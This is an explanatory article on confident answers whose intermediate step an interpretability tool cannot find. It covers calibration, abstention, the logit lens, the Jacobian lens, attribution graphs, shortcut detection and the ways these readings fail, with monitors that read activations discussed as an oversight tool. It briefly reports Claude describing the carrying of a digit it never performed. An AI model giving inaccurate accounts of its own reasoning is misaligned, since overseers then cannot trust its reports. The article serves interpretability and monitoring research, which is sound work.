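# Should an AI abstain when its answer is confident but an intermediate step is missing inside it?

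## Background: a confident answer with a step missing

Answering "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" takes two steps, identifying the animal as a spider and knowing that spiders have eight legs. The word "spider" isn't in the question and need not be in the answer, so someone who replies "8" has either worked out the animal silently or reached the number some other way. The same is true of a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another and underlies assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

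Researchers can now look inside a model for intermediate steps it doesn't write out. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of research by the company that makes Claude, includes this example: "spider" appears partway through Claude's processing, and Claude then answers "8". A second model might also answer "8" with the same near certainty, even though the tool that found "spider" in Claude finds nothing similar in it. A user who sees only the answers cannot tell the two models apart. It is not obvious whether the second model should have answered, checked its work, or declined, especially since its answer is correct.

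An intermediate step, such as "spider", is a fact or value that a model must work out to reach an answer, unless it takes a shortcut that bypasses the step, such as a memorised link between "webs" and "eight". In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may connect "Scarlett Johansson" with "United States" because the two appeared together in its training texts, and so name the right country without working out the year. An intermediate step is missing if a given reading tool fails to find it at a stated threshold. This does not prove that the model skipped the step, since the tool may have overlooked it.

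### Layers, activations and silent reasoning

A model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds an update to every list using information from that token and earlier ones. The model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face site, tries a version of the spider question on a small Google model with 34 layers. In models of this kind, the list for a single token at a single layer usually has several thousand numbers.

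*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper behind Anthropic's summary, describes what changes on the way up. At the first layer the list encodes little beyond the identity of the current token. By the last layer it holds what the model needs to predict the next one, and a fixed matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

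$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If "8" scores far above every rival, it gets nearly all of the probability.

Anything the model computes between the question and that final score must be in its intermediate activations. A model that answers the spider question in two steps needs some trace of "spider" there before it can retrieve the number of legs. But activations are unlabelled numbers, and the trace may take a form that nobody has learned to recognise.

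Latent reasoning means working out intermediate steps inside the network without writing them down. In a chain of thought, by contrast, the model writes the steps out as text before it answers: "The animal that spins webs is a spider. Spiders have eight legs. The answer is 8." Each written word becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next word, and people can read it too. In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) estimate that one token carries about 15 bits of information, while a list of 2,560 activations can carry around 41,000, some 2,700 times as much. The drawback, they point out, is that the silent states no longer correspond to explanations a person can read. Much of their survey concerns networks designed to loop over their own activations, but the spider question needs only the ordinary layers of an ordinary model.

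Models are still unreliable at latent reasoning. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) switched off written reasoning in three large open models and asked questions that combine two facts from memory. The models got only 37–64% of these right, although each had correctly answered the questions about the separate facts. When the questions combined four or more facts, they got at most 12% right. The same models combined two facts correctly every time when the researchers put the facts in the prompt. So we cannot assume that a model that has both facts about spiders has also combined them.

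### Two kinds of confidence, and calibration

Output confidence is how sure a model appears from outside, and there are two usual ways to measure it. Answer probability is the probability that the model gives to the words of its answer. For "8" this is a single number from the formula above. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$, one multiplies the probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_T$ of the tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it:

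$$P = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_T$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low scores just because they are long, so researchers often take the $T$-th root of the product, where $T$ is the number of tokens. For four tokens at 0.9 each, the product is 0.66 and its fourth root is 0.9. Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is of its answer, such as "I am 95% sure".

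Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that these measures are not interchangeable. A model's probabilities can match its accuracy while its stated percentages do not, or the reverse, and users normally see only the text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites studies that disagree about which measure deserves more trust, and shows that the result can depend on how one measures, even for identical answers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models carry fairly accurate internal information about whether they are right, but that this information and their stated confidence lie along almost unrelated directions in the activations, so stated confidence need not reflect it.

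A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its size. If a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, of which 54 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 28 are right, the gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points, and the error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points.

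Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet nobody can tell in advance which of its answers are right. The second spider model has the same problem, because even a perfectly calibrated 99% leaves one wrong answer in a hundred, and nobody can identify it from the confidence. For many current models, the public doesn't even know how often answers given at 99% confidence are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the published reports on nine model families, including the releases GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

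### Abstaining

To abstain is to decline to answer, for example by writing "I don't know". Some researchers define it more broadly. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Know Your Limits*, treat abstention as a spectrum from full refusal to mixed replies such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, counts "I am not sure" as abstaining, along with replies that point out a fault in the question, but not a direct answer without caveats. On these definitions, "Probably 8, but please check" is at least partial abstention. It seems better to treat a hedged answer like this as separate from abstaining, because it still gives the number to someone who needs it.

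A system usually decides whether to abstain by estimating its confidence and withholding the answer if the estimate falls below a threshold. Wen and colleagues fit this into a more general scheme with three scores between 0 and 1. The score $a(x)$ measures whether the question has an answer, $c(x,y)$ measures the model's confidence in its answer, and $h(x,y)$ measures whether the question and answer are acceptable by human values. The system declines if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. For cases in between, the designer chooses how to combine the scores.

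Under this scheme, the system answers the spider question both times, because the question has an answer and offends nobody, and both models are nearly certain. A missing step can change the outcome only if the designer lets $c$ depend on the activations as well as on the question and the answer. It is not clear in advance that this would be an improvement.

### The hard case

There are four combinations of what the tool finds and how sure the model appears. The percentages in the table are answer probabilities, made up for illustration.

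| | Model appears confident | Model appears unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool finds the step** | "Spider" found, "8" at 99%. Both signs favour answering. | "Spider" found, "8" at 45%. The doubt shows in the output confidence. |
| **Tool does not find the step** | No "spider", "8" at 99%. The signs conflict. | No "spider", "8" at 45%. Neither sign favours answering. |

The hard case is the bottom left, where the answer is confident but the step is missing. The other three are easier because they don't require a view on missing steps. At the top left, the only reason to doubt the answer is the ordinary risk that a confident answer is wrong, since a model can have "spider" in its activations and still get the number of legs wrong. In both right-hand cells the output confidence is already low, so an ordinary threshold catches the answer whether or not anybody has looked at the activations. The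 tool can still help locate the problem in those cells. If it finds "spider" and the model is still unsure, the trouble probably lies with the legs rather than the animal.

In the bottom-left cell, a rule based only on output confidence lets the answer through, while a rule that requires the step blocks it. Nothing in the text would alert a user to this conflict. Which answers fall in this cell also depends partly on two thresholds that someone has to choose: how strongly "spider" must register to count as found, and how high the probability must be to count as confident. A stricter setting on the tool moves answers from the top row to the bottom row without any change in the model.

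### Evidence, action, and who acts

Whether the missing step is evidence of error is an empirical question. Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 99% confidence, of which 10 are wrong, and the tool fails to find the step in 50 of the 1,000. If errors are equally common with and without the step, the 50 will contain half an error on average, and the missing step is no evidence of error. If 8 of the 10 errors fall among the 50, the error rate there is 16%, against about 0.2% elsewhere, and 99% badly overstates how reliable those 50 answers are. The model is calibrated in both cases, so telling them apart requires data on many answers, and the spider question is only one.

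How to handle the missing step also depends on the harm a wrong answer would do, the value of a right one, and the alternatives to abstaining. Even at a 16% error rate, 42 of the 50 answers are right, and a system that declines to answer withholds all of them. That may be sensible for a drug dose but excessive for a pub quiz, and there are milder options, such as having the model write out its steps. Detecting a problem also doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, studied a related failure in which the missing information is in the question rather than the activations. After training on such questions, one model identified the gap in its written reasoning 77.8% of the time but declined to answer only 63.6% of the time, so in at least 14% of cases it detected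 the problem and answered anyway.

The "AI" that abstains could be the model or the whole system around it. A tool measures the missing step from outside, and the model may not have access to that measurement. For the model itself to abstain, developers would probably have to train it to do so, and training on an internal signal can make that signal unreliable. A monitor, a separate program that reads the activations and intervenes, can work without that training. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar outside mechanism for unanswerable questions. It tracks the model's activations as the model reasons and pushes it towards declining once they contain enough signs that the question has no answer. Such a monitor needs access to the activations, which is available to the company that runs the model and to anyone who runs an open model on their own machines,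 but not to a customer who receives only text.

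## How an intermediate step is read from a model's activations

A monitor watching the spider question can only look for "spider" after converting the activations into words. The simplest way to do this reuses the model's own output stage, which rescales the last layer's activations and then applies the fixed matrix that scores every token. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, performs the same two operations at an earlier layer:

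$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is a token's list of activations at layer $\ell$, norm is the rescaling, and $W_U$ is the output matrix. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary by how likely it would be to come next if the remaining layers added nothing.

That assumption is reasonable near the end of the network but poor near the beginning, because the layers change the format of the information as well as adding to it. *J-Space* shows this in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the early layers, the logit lens lists filler words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26 of 34, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

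### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a correction for this change of format, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For every layer, the researchers measured how a small change to one token's activations alters the final-layer activations, both at that token and at every later one. They then averaged the tables over token positions and over a thousand ordinary texts:

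$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by this average table and then applies the usual output stage:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged, this becomes the logit lens.

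The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single text mixes an activation's general effect on what the model says with its effect in that particular text. In the spider question, a little more "spider" in the middle layers makes "8" more likely. A Jacobian from that question alone would link the spider direction to "8", and the lens might list the answer instead of the intermediate step. Almost none of a thousand unrelated texts involve the number of legs on a spider, so averaging over them leaves the effect that holds across contexts, which is that more "spider" makes the model more likely to write "spider", now or later.

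The J-lens includes later tokens because a model often retrieves a fact before it needs it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic asked him to write. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up "basketball", although that is unlikely to be the next word. Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to including later tokens. On the Gemma prompt, the J-lens lists "Spiders" from layer 21 and ranks it top at layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens shows anything similar.

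The choice of lens can determine whether a step counts as missing. Gurnee and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. On a question with the hidden step "Mars" and the answer "red", the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens skipped the step, putting "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onward. The J-lens recovered the steps best on all six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions like the spider one, and larger on arithmetic, rhymes, misspelled words and questions in other languages.

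The J-lens also takes little enough compute to use in a monitor. A lens averaged over only ten texts beat both alternatives, and reading an activation then takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

### Attribution graphs

A lens lists words, but attribution graphs try to show how one leads to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million "features". Each feature is active on few texts and often matches a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature pushes the others and the output, removed the weak links, and grouped related features by hand. Whatever the substitute fails to reproduce goes into "error nodes", which nobody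 can interpret.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" as its introductory example. The model completes it with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model both worked out the intermediate step and used a shortcut. Finding features for Texas therefore doesn't mean that the answer depended on them alone.

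The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Attribution graphs give the most detailed picture of any tool discussed here, but they are a poor basis for declaring a step missing. The researchers report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from the successes. When they looked for signs that the model plans its rhymes, they found features for the planned word in about half of the poems. In the other half, either the model had not planned or the substitute had no feature for the word, and they could not tell which.

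### Showing that the model uses the step

A word in a readout might be a by-product that plays no part in the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues changed the step and watched the answer. The J-lens gives every token a direction in the space of activations. Call the directions for "spider" and "ant" $v_s$ and $v_t$, and put them side by side in a matrix $V$. The researchers measured how much of each direction an activation $h$ contains, exchanged the two amounts, and left everything else alone:

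$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, extracts the two amounts $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

They repeated the test on 50 two-step factual questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true step. A swap succeeded if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top answer. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

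On Sonnet 4.5, swapping the step ("ant" for "spider") took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer ("6" for "8") directly, which suggests that the model uses the step before it has the answer. If the "spider" direction already contained some "8", and swapping in "ant" therefore brought in some "6", both swaps should work at the same depth. The result may not hold for every model. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated the test on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model, and the review reports that swapping the answer worked better than swapping the step throughout. Nanda suspects that their questions were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, which a model may represent as one general "Frenchness" plus a request for a country or a capital. If so, those questions hardly test whether the model takes two steps.

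A harder test is whether the part of an activation that the lens can read is the part that affects the answer. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each hidden step without the lens, by averaging the activations over prompts that imply the same step in different words and subtracting the average over all steps. They then split this representation into a combination of 25 J-lens directions, which typically captured 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. The table gives the share of trials in which the answer followed each swap.

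| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The lens part of the separately built representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The last row matters most for missing steps. Changing the remainder sometimes changes the answer, but almost only when later layers can carry the change back into the part the lens reads. So on these questions, the lens reads a small part of the activation that accounts for most of its effect on the answer. That makes an empty readout more informative than it would be if the model could reason equally well with the other 85–90% of the activation.

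The lens can also show several steps in order. Opus 4.5 answers "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, which requires computing 21 and then 42. In the J-lens readout, 21 reaches first place around layer 71, 42 does so about eight layers later, and 49 does so only in the final layers. To check this order another way, the researchers replaced each value using differences between average activations. Replacing 21 changed the answer only around layer 71, and replacing 42 did so around layer 79.

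On Sonnet 4.5, they also substituted 63 at different steps of this sum. Replacing 42 with 63 moved the model's answer towards 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 moved it towards 133 (63 × 2 + 7), so the model was evidently calculating with these values. Replacing the original 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, which suggests that the first addition happens outside the part that the lens reads and only its result arrives there. A monitor for arithmetic should therefore look for the results of steps rather than their inputs.

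Failed swaps are harder to interpret. In a separate test, the same researchers swapped countries, months, animals and small numbers in simple prompts such as "the capital of France is". The answer changed to match the swap in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was faint in the readout before the swap. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens. In the second case, a monitor would report a step as missing when it was present.

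### Sorting answers by route

A swap tests one step of one answer, and somebody has to choose a replacement and know what answer it implies. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, propose a measure that needs only a reading, the Attribute Rate Ratio. It sorts answers to two-step questions into latent reasoning and shortcuts. (Theirs is a different team from the one behind the Scarlett Johansson example.)

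They began with two-step questions that a given model answers correctly, such as one about the main language of the country where Machu Picchu is located. The hidden step is Peru and the answer is Spanish. A question went into the shortcut set if it failed any of three tests:

- the answer changed when the researchers replaced words with synonyms, a sign that the model had memorised the wording;
- the model still gave the right answer with "Machu Picchu" masked;
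- the model still gave the right answer with part of the relation masked, such as "the country where".

A question entered the latent-reasoning set only if it passed all three tests and had a single correct answer. The model also had to get both separate facts right and include the expected step in its written reasoning.

The measure applies the logit lens at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Machu Picchu", and takes the 1,000 highest-ranked tokens. For the hidden step $b$ and the answer $o$, the researchers collected related words from Wikipedia passages, leaving out common words and fragments. The attribute rate, AR, is the share of the 1,000 tokens that appear in such a collection. The ratio compares the two rates:

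$$\text{ARR}(b,o) = \log\frac{\text{AR}(b)}{\text{AR}(o)}$$

A value above 0 counts as latent reasoning, and a value of 0 or below counts as a shortcut. The researchers calculated it over a window of four to seven layers, around the depth where the rates level off. On Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, words related to the hidden step made up 58% of the list in the latent set, and words related to the answer made up 38%. In the shortcut set, the figures were 5% and 35%. With natural logarithms, these averages give about 0.4 for latent reasoning and −1.9 for shortcuts.

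Yang and colleagues tested eight models: two versions of Llama 2, two of Pythia (a family of open research models), and four small models that DeepSeek derived from its R1 reasoning model. The measure correctly sorted 89–92% of shortcuts and 86–89% of latent-reasoning cases. The measure's results also changed when the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on texts that put subjects and answers together. The share of step-related words in the latent set fell from 58% to 27%, while the share of answer-related words stayed almost the same.

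The accuracy of about 90% covers only clear cases. Of the 4,728 two-step questions for Llama 2 7B, 1,878 went into the shortcut set and 328 into the latent set, so more than half went into neither. At the published accuracies, the measure labels about 288 of the 328 latent cases correctly, but it also labels about 182 shortcuts as latent reasoning. Because the shortcut set is so much larger, a "latent" label is right only 61% of the time, and a "shortcut" label about 98%. Both percentages would change if there were fewer shortcuts. The sets also rest on masking tests and written reasoning, neither of which directly shows how the network reached its answer. Yang and colleagues say that their metric lacks rigorous verification.

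### A working definition of a missing step

To call a step missing, one has to say where one looked and how strong a trace would have counted. Published practice varies. Gurnee and colleagues required first place in the readout in some experiments and a place in the top 3, 10 or 25 in others. A definition for the spider question needs four choices: a band of layers $B$, a set of token positions $P$, a set of names $N(s)$ for the step $s$, and a rank threshold $k$. The best rank that any name of the step reaches is

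$$r(s) = \min_{\ell \in B,\; t \in P,\; w \in N(s)} \text{rank}_{\ell,t}(w)$$

and the step is missing if $r(s) > k$.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a suitable band of layers runs from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth. Below this band, the J-lens readouts are mostly noise, and above it they become predictions of the next word. In a 34-layer model, the same band would cover roughly layers 13 to 31, including those where "Spiders" appears in Gemma. But the limits differ between models, and Nanda's team found less clearly separated bands in Qwen, so a developer should measure the band for each model.

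The search should cover the token positions from the one that completes the clue, here "webs", to the last one before the answer. Searching only the last position isn't enough, because a model can store "spider" at "webs" and retrieve it later. Tokens after the answer don't count, since the model could infer "spider" from its own "8".

The set of names for an intermediate step should include plurals, capitalized forms and close variants, because Gemma's readout contained "Spiders", not "spider". It should also include other languages, because when Sonnet 4.5 gave the opposite of "small" in Chinese, its readout contained the English word "big".

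A reasonable starting threshold is rank $k = 25$. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens directions are typically active above chance at a given token, so a word ranked far below that is hard to distinguish from background.

Raising the threshold $k$ leads to fewer false alarms, in which the monitor reports a step missing although the model worked it out, but more misses, in which the monitor counts a step as found although the model bypassed it. For example, a miss might occur if "webs" brings "spider" into the readout by association while a memorised link supplies the "8". The invented figures below assume that the model worked out the step in 900 of 1,000 answers and bypassed it in the other 100.

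| Threshold | False alarms among the 900 | Shortcuts caught among the 100 | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | 360 | 99 | 78% |
| $k = 25$ | 45 | 90 | 33% |
| $k = 1{,}000$ | 9 | 40 | 18% |

If most answers involve real reasoning, even a good tool raises many false alarms, because it wrongly flags a small share of a large number of sound answers. Checking a wider band of layers, more positions or more names has the same effect as raising $k$, since each gives the step more chances to appear.

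To set the threshold with real data, a developer needs answers for which it is known whether the model used the intermediate step or a shortcut. Questions that the model still answers with the subject masked can serve as examples of shortcuts. Successful swaps can identify answers that depend on the step, but these are a biased sample because swaps tend to work where the concept is already strong in the readout. A threshold chosen on those answers alone would look safer than it is. Adding cases confirmed without the lens would be better, such as by replacing average activations, as in the check on 21 and 42.

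### Where the readings fail

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can identify an intermediate step only if the vocabulary has a single token for it. Many models split numbers into digits, for example, and have no single token for 22. In one question from Gurnee and colleagues, the hidden step was photosynthesis, and the J-lens's closest result was the fragment "phot". Its success fell sharply as the step grew from one token to four. The researchers therefore built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words, using average activations from passages that lead up to each word. It performed about equally well at every length, and using it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But it needs a few hundred runs of the model per word, and, like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer instead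 of the intermediate step.

Noise in the early layers also causes false alarms. Either those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or they do and the J-lens fails to read it. Results from the R-lens, a later variant, suggest that the J-lens's failure is at least part of the cause. The R-lens averages in the same way as the J-lens, but when tracing effects backwards through the network it treats some of the nonlinear parts as constants, so fewer errors build up. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens finds "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens only at layer 14. The R-lens recovers more steps than the J-lens on all but the smallest models tested. Usually the J-lens finds the same concept a few layers later, so the verdict on a missing step stays the same. Occasionally the J-lens never finds it. At the token "Verona", for example, the R-lens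 ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens leaves it below rank 1,000. A monitor with an R-lens could start its search at an earlier layer and avoid some of these false alarms.

A readout is also only a list of words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any sign that the model has connected them. For a question about two animals, the list could contain the right words even if the model has mixed up their roles. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers. The model can also do some tasks without putting the relevant fact into the part of its activations that the J-lens reads, and then no threshold will help.

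Nanda's review accepts the paper's central claim that models keep some intermediate values in a shared form that the J-lens can partly read. He rates the lens as more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. He expects it to overlook some concepts and to show many that the model isn't really using. A monitor for missing steps would therefore raise a false alarm when the lens overlooks a step that is present, and would miss a gap when the lens shows a step the model didn't use. Nobody has yet measured how often either error happens across ordinary questions.

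The Qwen replication suggests that whether a lens finds an intermediate step could depend on the model and the task. With a lens averaged over 25 texts, Nanda's team reproduced the results on other languages and on misspelled words. They also count word associations as a success, despite low scores. They failed to reproduce the results on arithmetic and rhyming, which Nanda thinks could reflect mistakes in the experiment or a weaker model. Whatever the cause, a monitor using that lens could report steps missing in many sums that Qwen gets right. Before relying on such a monitor, a developer would have to show, for each model and each type of question, that it finds steps known to be there.

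## What a missing step does and does not show

Suppose a developer has confirmed that a lens finds "spider" when it is there, and the lens still finds nothing behind a confident "8". At least five explanations remain:

- The model memorised the whole fact, for instance from a text about eight-legged animals that spin webs.
- It used a surface shortcut, such as a link between "webs", "legs" and "eight", which could produce the same answer to a different question.
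- It worked out the step, but in a form or order that the tool does not expect.
- The task is automatic, meaning that the model uses the information without putting it in a readable form.
- It guessed.

How much to doubt the answer depends on which of these explanations is correct. A memorised fact is about as reliable as the text it came from, and a step in an unexpected form is no reason for doubt. A shortcut or a guess may happen to be right, but that doesn't mean it will be right on the next question.

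More than one explanation can apply to the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes running in parallel in almost every prompt they investigated. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the sport that Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan promoted "basketball", and so did a general route, triggered by the word "sport", that promotes the names of sports.

### Memorised facts and shortcuts

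The shortcut from "Scarlett Johansson" to "United States" happens to give the right Olympic host for her birth year. For Emma Stone, an American born in 1988, the same kind of shortcut would give "United States" again, but the right answer is South Korea.

Yang and colleagues, who gave the Johansson example, checked how often such shortcuts are available. They searched a large public collection of training texts for the subjects and answers of an existing set of two-step questions about celebrities. For 85% of the questions, the subject and the answer appeared together in at least one document. A model may not have used the shortcut, but a right answer to one of these questions is weak evidence that it took both steps.

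The researchers therefore built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 questions for which the subject and the answer never appeared together in about 4.8 billion documents. They also discarded a question for any model that still answered it correctly with the subject removed, since that model might be guessing. Of the questions for which a model knows both separate facts, its score is the share it answers correctly without writing out the intermediate step. When the researchers repeated the test with similar questions and none of these precautions, the average score was about three times as high, so shortcuts and lucky guesses may account for most of what looks like latent reasoning on ordinary test questions.

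The results also depended heavily on the kind of step. The best of the 41 models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83% when the hidden step was a country but 7% when it was a year, and GPT-4o scored 85% and 6%. Their overall scores were only about 8% because almost 7,000 questions involve a year, while the country figures come from 166 questions. GPT-4o scored 93% when it wrote out its reasoning.

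Yang and colleagues also looked for the step itself in Mistral 7B, a small open model. They used a tool called Patchscopes to insert an activation from one prompt into a second prompt, then read what the model wrote. They found the hidden step more often in country questions than in year questions. Models also reason better on country questions when they don't write out the steps. But this compares types of question, so it doesn't show whether a missing step predicts an error in a particular answer.

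Researchers could rule out shortcuts almost completely for OLMo 7B because its full training record is public. They could check every text it had seen and test it at 557 points during training. One question asked for the national anthem of the country where Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located. OLMo learned that the university is in the Philippines and that the Philippine anthem is "Lupang Hinirang", and later began to answer the question correctly, although no training text mentioned both the university and the anthem. But it combined the facts on only 13 of 110 suitable questions.

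In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented facts instead. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked in which city Russ's spouse was born. The models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer directly.

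Two changes to this set-up led to some success. The first put both facts in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues suspect that this works because it links Russ directly to Showing, in which case the model has learned a shortcut. The second combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B the favourite programming languages of fictional people, then asked who created the language that a given person likes. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and silently answered about 20% of the combined questions. This is firm evidence of latent reasoning, because no text connects a fictional person with the real creator of a language. But 20% is far below the roughly 65% expected if the model combined the facts whenever it knew both.

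The same researchers tried to produce latent reasoning by training Llama 3 8B to make the intermediate step readable. While the model learned the invented facts, they rewarded it when the logit lens could read the spouse's name from its activations. The model learned to do this on the training questions, but the names did not appear on new questions and its accuracy did not improve.

They speculate that a model may store "Hay" in one form after looking up the name and need it in another form to start the next lookup. That would explain why a step can be found inside the model without having contributed to the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models retrieved the linking fact correctly, but later layers often failed to use it.

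### Silent reasoning in later models

Later models succeed much more often at combining facts without written reasoning. One test uses questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" (he died at 86, so the answer is radon). The questions have many possible answers and join unrelated facts, so guesses and memorised answers are unlikely to succeed. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of them and 34% of the three-step questions correctly. No model tested did much better than chance on four-step questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at answering multi-step questions without written reasoning.

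Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% and 34% only when the prompt continued after the question with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. Without filler it got 46% and 18%. The numbers contain no information about Tesla or radon, but they give the model more token positions at which to compute. A monitor that looks only at the words of the question could therefore overlook a step that the model worked out during the filler. (Gemini's scores are slightly less certain than the others, because its written reasoning could not be fully switched off and answers that visibly used it counted as wrong.)

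Many of the hidden steps in this test are numbers, such as Tesla's age. Models from 2024 could rarely use a year as a hidden step, so if one of them answered correctly and the year was missing, it would have been fair to suspect a shortcut. There is less reason to suspect one when a model can reason silently with numbers, particularly because the J-lens can miss numbers that the vocabulary splits into digits.

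Factual questions are also unusually well suited to a monitor because somebody can name the expected step in advance. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* blocked written reasoning on 43 benchmarks that include coding and the use of software tools. People would disagree about the intermediate steps in many tasks of that sort, and a monitor can't report a step as missing if nobody has specified it.

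### Steps in an unexpected form or order

Even in arithmetic, a model may reach the right answer without the expected step. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. At school, people learn to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. In the model's attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel routes instead. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other computes that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. A monitor looking for the carried 1 would report a missing step in a sound calculation.

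A list of expected steps can be wrong whether a person or the model writes it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, which it had not done. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, and learned to add through a separate process.

The steps can also appear in an unexpected order. If a model answers a question one fact at a time, the linking fact should become readable at an earlier layer than the answer, as happened with 21, 42 and 49 in Opus 4.5. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using questions with two to four steps. They applied Patchscopes to Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, an older open model, and considered only questions that the model answered correctly and for which it could also recall each fact separately. The table shows the results for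 individual questions on Llama 3 8B.

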